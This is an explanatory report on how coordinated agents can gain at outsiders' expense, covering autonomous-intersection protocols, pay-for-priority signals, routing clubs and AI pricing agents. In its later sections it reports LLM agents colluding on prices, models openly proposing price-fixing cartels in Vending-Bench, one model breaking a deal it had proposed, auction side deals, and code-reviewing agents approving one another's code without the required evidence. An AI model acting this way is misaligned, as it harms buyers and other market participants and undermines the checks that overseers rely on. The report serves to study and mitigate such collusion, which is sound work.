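A human driver can't send a request or promise to arrive in exactly 10.7 seconds, and the manager has no information about whether the driver will turn or go straight. One solution keeps the traffic light for human drivers and treats every path that the green light allows as occupied, even if no car is there. Autonomous cars may cross on red only if they avoid all those paths. Another solution reserves enough extra space and time around each human-driven car to cover whatever the driver might do.

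Either way, much of the junction stays empty for cars that never come. Rey and Levin report that Levin and Boyles found that the extra space caused significant delays, and that reservations improved on traffic signals only when about 80% of cars were autonomous. Sharon and Stone put the threshold at about 90% for the version that kept the traffic light. Below that share, the small gain came from autonomous cars turning right on red, which human drivers in the United States may generally do anyway. Later designs work at much lower shares.

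Passing such a threshold doesn't necessarily help the remaining human drivers. For junctions where more than 90% of cars are autonomous, Dresner and Stone proposed giving the green light to one lane at a time instead of a whole road. This leaves most of the junction free for autonomous cars to reserve and greatly reduces the average delay, but human drivers wait longer for their turn. They make up so little of the traffic that their longer waits barely affect the average.

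Rey and Levin propose a different division, in which autonomous cars get their own lanes and "blue phases", when only they may cross. The signals switch between blue and green phases according to the queues. In simulation, the scheme improved on ordinary signals in heavy congestion, but they found considerable trade-offs between the travel times of autonomous and human-driven cars, depending on how many of each there were.

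### Using the gaps that human drivers leave

Sharon and Stone's hybrid protocol keeps the traffic light and adds a sensor, such as a camera, that counts the vehicles approaching in each lane. The manager compares this count with the number of requests from that lane. If the sensor detects three vehicles but only two have sent requests, the manager assumes a human driver is present and keeps clear every path that the green light allows from that lane. If the numbers match, it can let other cars cross those paths.

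Suppose the light is green for northbound traffic, but the only northbound vehicle is an autonomous car turning right. Under the hybrid protocol, an autonomous car on the side road can cross on red. The original protocol would have refused it to protect human drivers, even though none were present. The hybrid protocol approves every request the original would have approved, and some others.

Human drivers keep their green light when autonomous cars are allowed to cross on red, so they risk little extra delay. At a simulated four-way junction where all cars followed the same turning rules, both human-driven and autonomous cars had shorter delays than with ordinary signals. Human drivers probably gain because autonomous cars that cross on red are no longer in the queue ahead of them. At a three-way junction with 1% autonomous cars, human drivers' delays stayed about the same.

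Human drivers give up some freedom. They may not change lanes near the junction, because a last-moment change could take them into a path that the manager had already given to someone else.

### Favouring autonomous cars on purpose

Sharon and Stone also wanted autonomous cars to have an advantage over human-driven ones, "so as to incentivize drivers to transition". They assumed autonomous cars are safer and more efficient. They studied creating this advantage by changing which turns each lane allows. If human drivers may go in only one direction from each lane, the manager has fewer possible paths to keep clear, and autonomous cars get more reservations.

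The drawback is that human drivers can't spread out across the lanes. In the simulated four-way junction, 60% of the traffic went straight on. Under the strictest rules, all the human drivers going straight had to share one of the three lanes. The table shows how many vehicles crossed per hour in fairly heavy traffic, when 600 vehicles an hour were due to arrive in each lane.

| Turning rules | Signals only | 10% autonomous | 50% autonomous |
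|---|---|---|---|
| Strict for everyone | 4,989 | 5,065 | 5,367 |
| Flexible for everyone | 6,242 | 6,309 | 6,514 |
| Strict for human drivers, free for autonomous cars | 4,983 | 5,075 | 5,804 |

When 10% of cars were autonomous, the rules that favoured them let through about 1,230 fewer vehicles per hour than flexible rules for everyone. Flexible lanes with no reservations moved more vehicles than strict lanes did when half the cars were autonomous.

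Sharon and Stone recommend flexible rules for everyone if the aim is to reduce congestion. If the aim is to encourage people to buy autonomous cars while these make up less than 10% of traffic, they recommend restricting human drivers as much as possible. A city that followed the second recommendation would slow down at least nine in ten drivers to persuade them to change cars.

### Tests with real traffic data

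A more realistic test did not support the advice to favour autonomous cars. Parks-Young and Sharon (2022), in *Intersection Management Protocol for Mixed Autonomous and Human-Operated Vehicles*, simulated three junctions in Utah using traffic counts from 5 a.m. to 8 p.m. on one day in March 2019. The next table, with figures from their *Technical Report* (2022), shows the average delay of all vehicles at one of the junctions, where 900 East meets 5600 South, when the signals ran on a fixed timetable. Most of the figures are underestimates, because queues grew longer than the simulated roads could hold.

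| Share of autonomous cars | Same turns for everyone | Extra turns for autonomous cars |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 s | 83 s |
| 10% | 68 s | 106 s |
| 20% | 56 s | 109 s |
| 50% | 32 s | 95 s |
| 90% | 10 s | 12 s |

Allowing autonomous cars extra turns caused delay because those cars blocked lanes. If an autonomous car wants to turn left from a lane in which human drivers may only go straight, the green light doesn't cover its turn. It needs a reservation, and a steady stream of oncoming human drivers prevents it from getting one. Every car behind it has to wait despite the green light. Two autonomous cars facing each other can even block one another, because the manager detects human drivers in both lanes but not that they are stuck behind the turning cars. Allowing everyone the same turns avoids most of these problems.

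Parks-Young and Sharon also found that the original hybrid protocol was usually worse than the signals cities already have. The protocol requires a fixed timetable. Many modern signals instead stay green longer when more cars arrive and adjust their timing to recent traffic. At 900 East, such signals kept the average delay to about 32 seconds without any autonomous cars. With fixed signals, half the traffic had to be autonomous to match that delay.

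They therefore extended the protocol to work with modern signals. Since the end of a green light can't be predicted exactly, the manager calculates the earliest and latest possible times and protects human drivers' paths for the whole interval. Average delay at the three junctions was 30 to 34 seconds with no autonomous cars, 28 to 31 with 10%, and 21 to 22 with 50%. It fell below one second only when every car was autonomous. The extended protocol never did worse than the modern signals alone, and the improvement was statistically significant once more than 15% of cars were autonomous.

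These averages combine both kinds of car, but in the tests with fixed signals and equal turning rules, Parks-Young and Sharon found that autonomous cars' delays stayed close to human drivers' because autonomous cars often got stuck behind human drivers. Shared lanes give human drivers some protection, since a junction can't speed up autonomous cars much while human drivers are in their way. Separate lanes, as in Rey and Levin's scheme, would remove that protection.

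### Paying for a green light

A junction can also sell priority. Matteo Vasirani and Sascha Ossowski proposed an auction in which cars bid for reservations, so that drivers in a hurry can cross first. In their simulations, the winning bidders waited less but the average delay rose. Drivers who wouldn't pay the minimum price had to take another route. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) uses their design to examine the legal and ethical questions that such preferential treatment raises.

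Paying more doesn't always get drivers much better service. Rey and Levin cite a study in which cars that bid high got stuck behind cars that bid low. Another design pools the bids of all the cars making the same movement, and people who paid more under it got much the same service as those who didn't.

The most detailed figures on people who don't pay come from Gende's (2015) master's thesis at Clemson University, *Using Connected Vehicle Technology to Implement a Pay for Priority System*. Gende simulated afternoon traffic on two main roads in Clemson, South Carolina, with a model that reproduced measured traffic volumes and travel times. A connected car approaching a junction could request priority for a fee of 0.4 to 1.4 US cents. The signal then turned green early or stayed green longer, within a limit. Other cars on the same road could use the extra green time for free.

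Gende tried three rules for who could request priority. The table gives the average delay per vehicle across the network, which was about 48.4 seconds without any priority requests.

| Who may ask for priority | Share of connected cars | Connected cars | Other vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars from any direction | 10% | 52.4 s | 55.5 s |
| Cars from any direction | 50% | 61.4 s | 61.3 s |
| Cars on the main roads, both directions | 10% | 43.9 s | 47.6 s |
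| Cars on the main roads, both directions | 50% | 59.1 s | 59.4 s |
| Cars on the main roads, busier direction | 10% | 38.6 s | 42.1 s |
| Cars on the main roads, busier direction | 50% | 44.6 s | 45.1 s |
| Cars on the main roads, busier direction | 90% | 50.2 s | 50.5 s |

When cars from any direction could request a green light, even drivers who paid to do so had longer delays than before the scheme existed. When 10% of cars were connected, connected cars waited three seconds less than the others, so each driver had a reason to pay, but everyone would have been better off if nobody could. The loss is a case of separate optimisation, because each car requested its own green light and requests from different directions conflicted.

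When only cars in the busier direction could request green time, drivers who paid nothing also saved time, about six seconds each when 10% of cars were connected. Gende considered this version fair as long as no more than half the cars paid, since everyone's average delay fell. But the averages cover the whole network, so they don't show what happened to people on side streets, who face a longer red light whenever the main road's green is extended. Some of the saving may come from giving the busier road more green time, which a city could do without charging anyone.

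The U.S. Department of Transportation's summary of the thesis, *Enabling connected vehicles to pay for priority at signalized intersections* (2017), reports benefits up to three times the costs when 10% of cars are connected. Nearly all of that benefit is time saved. In Gende's middle estimate, the fees would raise about $3,200 a year, while the time saved by all drivers would be worth about $60,700. The case for the scheme therefore depends on how it affects people who don't pay.

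### Pedestrians and cyclists

Most of these simulations leave out pedestrians. Parks-Young and Sharon list them as future work, and the modern signals in their simulation can be green for as little as four seconds. At 1.2 metres a second, a pedestrian walks about five metres in that time and would need 17 seconds to cross a 20-metre road. Allowing for pedestrians would lengthen many short green phases and reduce the savings for cars.

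The problem is greater at a junction where every car is autonomous and waits less than a second on average. The junction manager sends cars through small gaps in the crossing traffic. A pedestrian needs all the cars on that road to stop for much longer, and nothing prompts the manager to stop them unless somebody has built a way for pedestrians to request a crossing.

Cyclists face a further risk under the hybrid protocol. At an ordinary junction, a green light protects a cyclist even if no sensor has noticed the bicycle. The protocol's manager, however, keeps a path clear only if the sensor detects more vehicles than have sent requests. If the sensor missed a bicycle, the manager could treat the lane as empty and let a car cross in front of the cyclist. Sharon and Stone describe their procedure as safe because it never mistakes a human-driven vehicle for an autonomous one, but that depends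 on the sensor detecting everything approaching the junction.

Fairness measures can leave out people who aren't in connected cars. In *Intervention Strategies for Fairness and Efficiency at Autonomous Single-Intersection Traffic Flows*, Ghori, Adil and colleagues (2025) count a junction as fair when autonomous vehicles cross in the order they arrived. Because the measure compares only autonomous vehicles, a junction could get a perfect score no matter how long pedestrians waited.

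The same technology can give priority to other road users instead of cars. Gende cites a 2014 simulation by He and colleagues in which only pedestrians, public transport and emergency vehicles could request priority, while cars relied on the normal signal. Delay fell by 14% for pedestrians and by about 26% for public transport, with no significant effect on cars.

### Three cars that change a traffic light

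In the examples so far, each car sends the junction a request. A group of cars can also influence a signal without sending one, by changing where they drive. *Equilibria in routing games with connected autonomous vehicles may not be strong* describes connected cars that gain this way by switching routes together, and calls such a group a club.

In the main example, ten connected autonomous cars and five human drivers make the same trip every day, taking either Route 0 or the longer Route 1. The routes meet at a traffic light with a 50-second cycle. Route 0 normally gets 21 seconds of green and Route 1 gets 19, with the remaining ten seconds used for changing between them. If at least two cars use Route 1, the signal's plan changes overnight to 31 seconds for Route 1 and nine for Route 0.

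At first, all 15 vehicles take Route 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because a single car that switched to Route 1 would have a longer drive and wouldn't change the signal. It also minimizes total travel time.

Now cars 1, 5 and 6 agree to take Route 1. Once the signal has adjusted, their trips fall from 58, 59 and 59 seconds to 52, 52 and 57, saving 15 seconds in all.

The other 12 vehicles have to get through on nine seconds of green. Car 0, which used to arrive in 27 seconds, now needs 77. The difference is exactly one signal cycle, so it probably misses the green light that it used to catch. Car 7 goes from 51 seconds to 59. The average for all ten connected cars rises from 48.3 seconds to 56.6, which adds 83 seconds to their total. Since the three members saved 15 seconds, the other seven must have lost about 98:

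7 others' loss = 83 + 15 = 98 seconds

For every second the club gains, the other connected cars lose more than six. The human drivers, who all stay on Route 0, also lose time, though it isn't clear how much. The paper reports that average travel time rose by about 30%, with slightly larger losses for human drivers than for connected cars. That is hard to reconcile with its figures for the connected cars, whose average travel time rose by only 17%.

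Unlike the competition for green lights in Clemson, this harm depends entirely on coordination, because none of the three cars would move if they couldn't arrange to move together.

### Why a fixed signal prevents the club

The club gains only because the signal responds to it. A short proof shows that no group could gain this way if the green times were fixed.

Suppose the opposite, that a group leaves Route 0 for the empty Route 1 and every member arrives sooner. Consider the last member to drive along Route 1.

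1. This car is faster with the group than it was at the start, because every member gains.
2. At the start, it could not have gained by switching alone, because the situation was a Nash equilibrium. It must therefore be faster on Route 1 with the group than it would be there alone.
3. But if it were alone on Route 1, it would face the same signal with no cars ahead of it. The other members can only slow it down.

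Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so no such group exists. With a responsive signal, step 3 fails because the other members add green time. The same researchers found no clubs in a similar network with a yield sign instead of a traffic light.

The proof applies when everyone starts on one route and the other is empty. It doesn't rule out other kinds of joint move on networks where both routes already carry traffic.

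It also shows that the club faces a difficulty on the first day. Before the signal has changed, the last car in the group gains nothing by switching and probably loses time, so somebody has to accept a bad trip and trust the others to come back the next day.

### What happens when others react

Drivers of unconnected cars eventually notice that their trips have become slower, and some change routes too. The table covers the connected cars whose times the paper reports individually.

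| Vehicles on Route 1 | Car 0 | Car 1 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 | Average of ten connected cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 s | 58 s | 59 s | 59 s | 51 s | 48.3 s |
| 1, 5, 6 | 77 s | 52 s | 52 s | 57 s | 59 s | 56.6 s |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 77 s | 52 s | 53 s | 57 s | 52 s | 55.8 s |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 | 53 s | 53 s | 53 s | 57 s | 71 s | 55.1 s |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 53 s | 53 s | 53 s | 57 s | 60 s | 54.4 s |
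| 0, 1, 5, 6 and human driver 13 | 54 s | 57 s | 52 s | 56 s | 60 s | 59.9 s |

Car 7 can cut its trip back to 52 seconds by following the club. Car 0 then follows too, which cuts its trip from 77 seconds to 53 but slows car 7 to 71, so car 7 returns to Route 0. Driver 13, a human, then gains by moving to Route 1. After that, no single driver can gain by switching.

After everyone has adapted, Car 0's trip still takes twice as long as it did originally, and the ten connected cars average nearly 60 seconds instead of 48. Car 0 can't undo the change by going back to Route 0, because the signal would still count enough cars on Route 1 to keep its new plan. The three founding members have no reason to leave, since each is still a little faster than at the start.

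The usual hope that people will adjust is therefore only partly justified. With adjustment, car 0 avoids the worst of its loss, but most of the connected cars are worse off in the new equilibrium than in the old one.

### How common might such clubs be?

The researchers found clubs in 244 combinations of settings, so the effect doesn't depend on one particular combination. They varied the green times before and after the change, used either 15 or 23 vehicles, and set the signal to respond to either two or three cars on Route 1. They didn't choose these settings to represent real junctions, so the count doesn't measure how often clubs would form in a city.

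The signal's rule is also unusually crude. When the club forms, the road with three cars gets 31 seconds of green and the road with 12 cars gets nine seconds. If the signal divided its 40 seconds of green in proportion to the traffic, the road with three cars would get eight seconds. Real signals give more time to roads with more traffic, which is what the club exploits, but most would not react so strongly to two cars.

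Finding a club also takes a lot of information. In the example, a leader knows how long every car's trip would take under each of the 1,024 ways the ten connected cars could split between the routes. Each additional car doubles that number. A large fleet operator could use past data and overnight simulations to search for good groups without checking every combination, but it would still need to predict when other people will leave and know how the signal works. No one has shown that this is practical on a real road network or observed such a club in traffic.

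The example also shows that connected cars can lose, not just human drivers. The vehicle with the largest reported loss, car 0, is a connected autonomous car. It could have received an invitation and followed the plan as easily as cars 1, 5 and 6, but the club formed without it. If operators sold membership of such clubs, someone could own a connected car and still be an outsider.

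## Do AI pricing agents learn to overcharge buyers?

Two shops on the same street sell similar drinks, and each lets an AI agent set its prices. The agents can see each other's prices but can't exchange messages. If both keep their prices high, the shops earn more at the expense of their customers, who are the outsiders here.

In simulated markets, agents built on language models often set prices above the competitive level. Two patient agents kept prices 22% above it, but five kept them only 3% above. Researchers disagree about how many of these agents are colluding and how many are pricing badly.

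### Why fear of a rival can keep prices high

The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price when sellers compete only once. Two sellers would both earn more if both charged more than this, but each would then have an incentive to undercut the other.

Sellers that compete repeatedly can keep prices high without an agreement. A shop that cuts its price today wins customers, but its rival can cut tomorrow, and both then earn less for as long as the low prices last. A seller that expects this response and cares enough about later profit leaves its price alone. Economists call this tacit collusion. The sellers don't need to communicate, but each must be able to see the others' prices and respond to them.

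### What buyers lose in a standard example

Most of the experiments on pricing agents use the same simulated market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost them $1 each. The share of people who buy from seller 1 follows the logit formula, which also describes how drivers choose between roads:

share of seller 1 = exp[(2 − p₁)/μ] / (exp[(2 − p₁)/μ] + exp[(2 − p₂)/μ] + 1)

p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, 2 is each product's quality in dollars, and μ = 0.25 measures how much buyers' tastes vary. The 1 at the end represents the option of buying nothing, which is worth zero.

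A seller that raises its price slightly earns more from each remaining customer but loses some customers to its rival and some altogether. The two effects balance when

(price − 1) × (1 − the seller's share) = 0.25

With two identical sellers, that happens at about $1.47, the competitive price. A monopolist that owned both products wouldn't mind customers switching between them, so it would lose only the people who stopped buying. Its best price satisfies

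(price − 1) × (share of people who buy nothing) = 0.25

which gives about $1.93. The table shows the results for 100 potential buyers.

| | Both charge $1.47 | Both charge $1.93 | One charges $1.66, the other $1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who buy | 94 | 73 | 84 |
| Profit of each seller | $22.30 | $33.75 | $41.20 and $20.00 |

When both sellers move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, 73 of every 100 potential buyers still buy and pay 45 cents more each, or $33 in total. Another 21 stop buying and lose about $6 of benefit between them. Buyers therefore lose $39 per period. The sellers gain only $23, because they lose $10 of profit on the sales that no longer happen. Together, buyers and sellers are $16 worse off.

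The last column of the table shows why high prices are hard to keep. A seller that cuts its price from $1.93 to $1.66 earns $7.40 more that period. But if both sellers then drop to $1.47, each earns about $11.50 less per period than before the cut, so one period of low prices more than cancels the gain. If prices never recover, the cut is profitable only for a seller that values a dollar of next period's profit at less than about 40 cents this period.

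### Programs that learned by trial and error

In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can reach high prices in this market without anyone telling them to. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible price in each situation. A situation here is the pair of prices that the sellers charged last time. After every period the program updates one score:

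new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + γ × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate α was 0.15. The weight on the future, γ, was 0.95, so the next period's profit counted almost as much as the current one's.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, repeated the experiment in 100 simulated markets and got an average price of about $1.80. When they forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own by 1.3 times as much, and the first program lost money. This looks like tacit collusion, but the programs also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they were reacting to any departure from the usual price and not only to undercutting.

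These programs needed 2.5 million periods of practice, which would take almost five years for a shop that changed its prices every minute. Competitors can also exploit such programs easily, so people had good reason to doubt that real shops would use them.

### Language models that see only each other's prices

A language model can set prices without practicing first. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in the same market in runs of 300 periods. They gave each agent its own cost, a price ceiling, both sellers' recent prices, and its own sales and profits. They didn't tell it the demand formula or that its rival was an AI. Each agent could write notes to itself for the next period but couldn't contact the other agent.

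The researchers compared two prompts, the written instructions given to the agents. Both made long-run profit the top priority, and they differed in only a few lines. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability", while the other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in 21 runs each. The first brought profits close to the monopoly level, and some prices were higher than a monopolist would choose. With the second, the average price was $1.69, about halfway between competitive and monopoly pricing. At that price, 100 potential buyers lose about $20 per period. The second prompt probably just shifted the agents' focus to undercutting, since GPT-4 could already predict that lower prices sell more. A shopkeeper could write either prompt without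 intending collusion.

To test whether worry about price wars contributed to the high prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulations to an early period and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Across 3,024 such tests, the agents' next prices were on average 3.9 cents higher than in the original runs. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 3.8 cents. The agents' written plans therefore affect what they charge. But four cents is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the original plans mentioned price wars. The tests measured only the next price, so they don't show how much the effect would build up over 300 periods.

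In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the first prompt. The average price was $1.79 and the median was $1.72. Each seller earned an average of $27.19 per period, compared with $22.29 under competition, so the problem remained after two years of progress in language models.

When products are identical and the cheapest seller wins every customer, sellers should undercut each other until the price is close to cost, and standard learning programs usually do. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that agents using Fish and colleagues' first prompt kept prices high in this kind of market too, although the result depended on how the sellers had set up their agents.

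### Mixed sellers and crowded markets

Sellers in a real market rarely use identical agents with identical goals. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much such differences affect collusion, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1. They made agents patient or impatient by changing the period over which they told each one to maximise profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
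|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agents built on a larger and a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

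Most of these results fit the theory. An impatient seller takes the quick profit from undercutting, and a seller that can't see its rival's past prices can't tell when to respond to a cut. Differences in model size had little effect on the final price, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

The jump to 36% with three sellers is harder to explain. Part of it may come from a wider gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. In the standard example, a third seller lowers the competitive price to $1.37 but raises the monopoly price to $2.00, because more people buy something when there are more products to choose from. The monopoly price is then 46% above the competitive price, up from 31% with two sellers. If the same happened in Keppo and colleagues' market, three sellers had more room to raise prices than two did.

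Variety among sellers and a fifth competitor lowered prices, which is encouraging for buyers. That protection would weaken if most sellers in a market bought the same agent and gave it the same goal.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Tran and Yu argue that high prices alone don't prove collusion. A cartel lasts only if its members expect punishment for cheating, so Tran and Yu test for punishment. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, notes and random numbers. In the copy, they force one seller to cut its price by 10% for one period, then compare its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. If both sellers were charging $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that matches the cut charges $1.63 in the next period.

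Some response to a rival's price cut is normal competition. A seller interested only in current profit would cut its own price by about four cents for every ten cents its rival cut, because its customers now have a better alternative. Only a larger cut could count as punishment.

This baseline weakens one piece of earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 agents' prices tended to follow their rival's previous price, by about one cent for every ten with the first prompt, and read this as a sign of reward and punishment. Tran and Yu found a stronger link, about two cents for every ten, in a model that had no reason to punish a rival because they had told it to ignore future profit.

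Of the nine language models that Tran and Yu tested as pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished rivals without being told to. Several of the others charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rivals. One sign is that their prices depended on the currency unit. A sensible seller keeps the same percentage markup if every cost and price is ten times larger. When Tran and Yu made that change for agents based on Mistral-7B, a small open model, their prices relative to costs fell from three-quarters of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to almost the competitive level.

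The table compares sellers that charged nearly the same price but responded very differently to a price cut.

| Sellers | Usual price | Rival's cut for every 10 cents cut by the other seller |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | $1.80 | 13 cents |
| GPT-5.2 agents in one session | $1.81 | 10 cents |
| Mistral-7B agents | $1.81 | less than 1 cent |

GPT-5.2's behaviour varied widely between sessions. Tran and Yu ran eight sessions of 100 periods using Fish and colleagues' first prompt. Two sessions settled at prices typical of a cartel, about $1.81 and $1.87. Another settled at about $2.56, so far above the monopoly price that the sellers earned less than they would have by competing. Average profit across the sessions was 14% above the competitive level, a difference that could be due to chance.

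The agents responded to price cuts much more consistently. In the two cartel-like sessions, the rival matched every forced cut in full. One agent wrote in its notes that its aim was "preserving the stable $1.81 focal equilibrium". Its policy worked much like a shop's promise to match any lower price, so a competitor's discount wins customers only briefly.

Tran and Yu then restarted that session with the same notes and price history but told the agents that only current profit counted. This time the rival lowered its price by about four cents after each ten-cent cut, as an ordinary competitor would. This is good evidence that GPT-5.2 had been matching cuts to protect future profit, although it comes from only four forced cuts in one session.

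Depending on their training, pairs of AI sellers can also charge similarly high prices but respond differently when one seller cuts its price. Tran and Yu trained some copies of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against a rival that copied the model's last price, and others against a rival that repeatedly undercut it. When they paired copies of the same trained model, both kinds of pair could charge twice their cost and earn about one and a half times the competitive profit. Pairs trained against the price-copying rival ignored price cuts, so either seller could have gained by undercutting the other. Pairs trained against the undercutting rival matched price cuts, which made a 10% cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

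### Why the cause matters if buyers pay either way

Keppo and colleagues defend measuring prices instead of motives. They argue that high prices hurt consumers whatever process led to them, and that nobody can observe the motives of human executives either. They are right that prices measure harm. At $1.81, 100 potential buyers lose about $30 per period whether their sellers are GPT-5.2 agents that would match a price cut or Mistral-7B agents that would ignore it.

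How to bring prices down depends on why the agents overcharge. If they ignore their rivals, a new competitor can undercut them and keep the customers, and their owners have a reason to fix them because a better agent would earn more. If they match every price cut, undercutting doesn't pay, and the owners have no reason to change anything. Delaying sellers' access to each other's prices would weaken agents that match cuts but would not affect agents that ignore their rivals.

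The distinction also separates coordination from other causes of harm. Two Mistral-7B agents that charge too much without responding to each other are optimising badly on their own, not coordinating. Such errors should become rarer as models improve, while tacit collusion could become more common.

GPT-5.2 may be an early sign of this, but it is only one model. It ran with high reasoning effort and detailed notes carried over from period to period. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, didn't punish price cuts at the same effort setting, and Tran and Yu can't tell whether GPT-5.2's behaviour came from the model or from the notes. They didn't run the pricing test on more recent leading models, so their results provide little evidence about the agents that sellers can buy now.

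### Agents that can write to each other

Many real agents can send messages as well as watch prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a test by the company Andon Labs in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent orders stock, negotiates with suppliers and sets prices. In a competitive version called Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another.

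In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel there. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and Futurism quotes the model's output: "My pricing coordination worked!" The model's competitors had accepted an open proposal to fix prices, so nobody needed to infer collusion from their behaviour.

Later models differed in their willingness to collude on prices. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Opus 4.8 turning down a joint price rise as "risky and probably against the rules". The model's refusals seemed to come from fear of consequences, while an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had cited ethics. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model, Claude Fable 5, competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only one of the three to propose price collusion. It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of twelve runs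 of the company's other business simulations.

Agreements between agents can break down quickly. In a test from the summer of 2026, three models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). A one-cent discount leaves nearly all of the markup in place, so buyers benefit little unless it sets off further cuts.

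Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) adds that the models started coordinating after learning that their machines would compete on a busy street. None of these accounts gives a competitive price for the simulated market, so they can't show how much buyers overpaid. Some models also suspected they were in a simulation and might behave differently with real customers.

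*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested 13 models in simulated auctions with three AI buyers and three AI sellers. The agents could use a chat channel, but nobody told them what to use it for. With every model, sellers used it to propose minimum prices, and some took turns making the most profitable sale. A separate model rated each game for anti-competitive conduct on a ten-point scale. The share of games that scored at least seven ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These shares are only as reliable as the rating model, and they don't measure the cost to buyers.

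Some sellers also made deals with individual buyers. In one case, a seller offered to ask for 40 if the buyer bid 64. The auction set the price halfway between the two, at 52. Both could have named 52 and got the same price, but the low ask and high bid helped them get matched ahead of everyone else. This hurt the other buyers and sellers, who had agents in the auction but no part in the deal.

### Traders who profit from hidden information

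Trading programs can also gain at the expense of people outside their group. Dou, Goldstein and Ji studied this in a standard model of a financial market, which Tran and Yu also use. In this model, a few traders know what an asset is worth, while other people trade it for reasons unrelated to its value, such as needing cash. A market maker, the dealer who sets the price, sees only the total of all orders, not who placed them.

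If the informed traders buy heavily, others can infer what they know from the total orders, and the price they pay rises. Each therefore holds back a little. If they all hold back further, they hide their information better and earn more.

With two informed traders and a market maker that adjusts to their behaviour, the model's equations imply that the price reveals two-thirds of the traders' information if they compete, but only half if they act as a cartel. The cartel also raises uninformed traders' losses by about 6% and makes the price less accurate for everyone who relies on it.

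Dou, Goldstein and Ji found that Q-learning traders can reach such outcomes in two ways. When there is little random trading to mask individual orders, they punish a trader that trades more aggressively than the others. When there is more random trading, they avoid large orders because of a learning error. A large order sometimes loses money by bad luck, and the trader then stops placing large orders, so it never learns that they usually make money.

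Tran and Yu confirmed the error in their own simulation. Two Q-learning traders ended up 86% of the way from competition to a cartel, yet neither reacted when the other traded more aggressively. Deviating would have earned a trader an extra 23% of one period's profit. Here too, outsiders can lose even when the agents don't coordinate.

Language models have not shown the same ability. In Tran and Yu's tests, models that were not told to punish never did so as traders, and they earned no more than competing traders would. GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly the competitive equilibrium amount. The laboratory evidence that language models can overcharge buyers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they can exploit uninformed traders.

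### What brings prices down?

Changing an agent's instructions is the easiest remedy, but the results are hard to predict. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should compete harder, so Fish and colleagues added a line to the second prompt saying that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price stayed at $1.69, and the agents wrote about price wars more often than before. Keppo and colleagues, however, got competitive prices from impatient agents, perhaps because they specified the period that counted instead of stating a general preference.

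Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared a written warning with stronger measures, using agents based on DeepSeek-V3.1 and the same market and prompts as Fish and colleagues. Without any of these measures, Garra's agents overcharged less than Fish and colleagues' agents did. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the second prompt, the average price was below the competitive level.

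The warning lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Deducting a penalty from the agents' profits worked better, bringing prices close to the competitive level and removing the significant difference between the two prompts. The penalty represented the damages a seller could expect to pay if caught, and it grew with the overcharge.

The standard example shows why such a penalty can work. At the monopoly price, each seller overcharges its customers by about $16.50 in total and earns $11.50 more than it would by competing. A one-in-four chance of paying back three times the overcharge would cost the seller about $12.40 on average, more than it gains. But to set the penalty, a regulator has to know the competitive price, which Garra could calculate from the demand formula but a regulator in a real market would have to estimate. Real damages may also arrive years later, when the agent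 that set the price is no longer in use.

Adding a seller that set its prices at random was the most effective measure. With either prompt, the original sellers' prices then fell below the competitive level for a market with such an entrant. A random seller is hard to collude with because its next price doesn't depend on how the others behave. But someone would have to pay to run it, and the experiment doesn't show whether an ordinary new competitor would have the same effect.

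Removing the reward for collusion may not end it once agents have a shared history. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's code and had learned to approve it without the evidence the rules required. After being told that this would no longer earn them anything, pairs based on three different models still did it in 56%, 97% and 100% of cases. Erasing both agents' memories ended the behaviour in every pair. Cahyono also tried a pricing market, but it gave no usable test, so nobody knows whether high prices would persist in the same way. Pricing agents that keep notes on their rivals could continue to collude after their instructions change, and a regulator that ordered new prompts might also need to order the notes deleted.

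## Have pricing algorithms raised prices in real markets?

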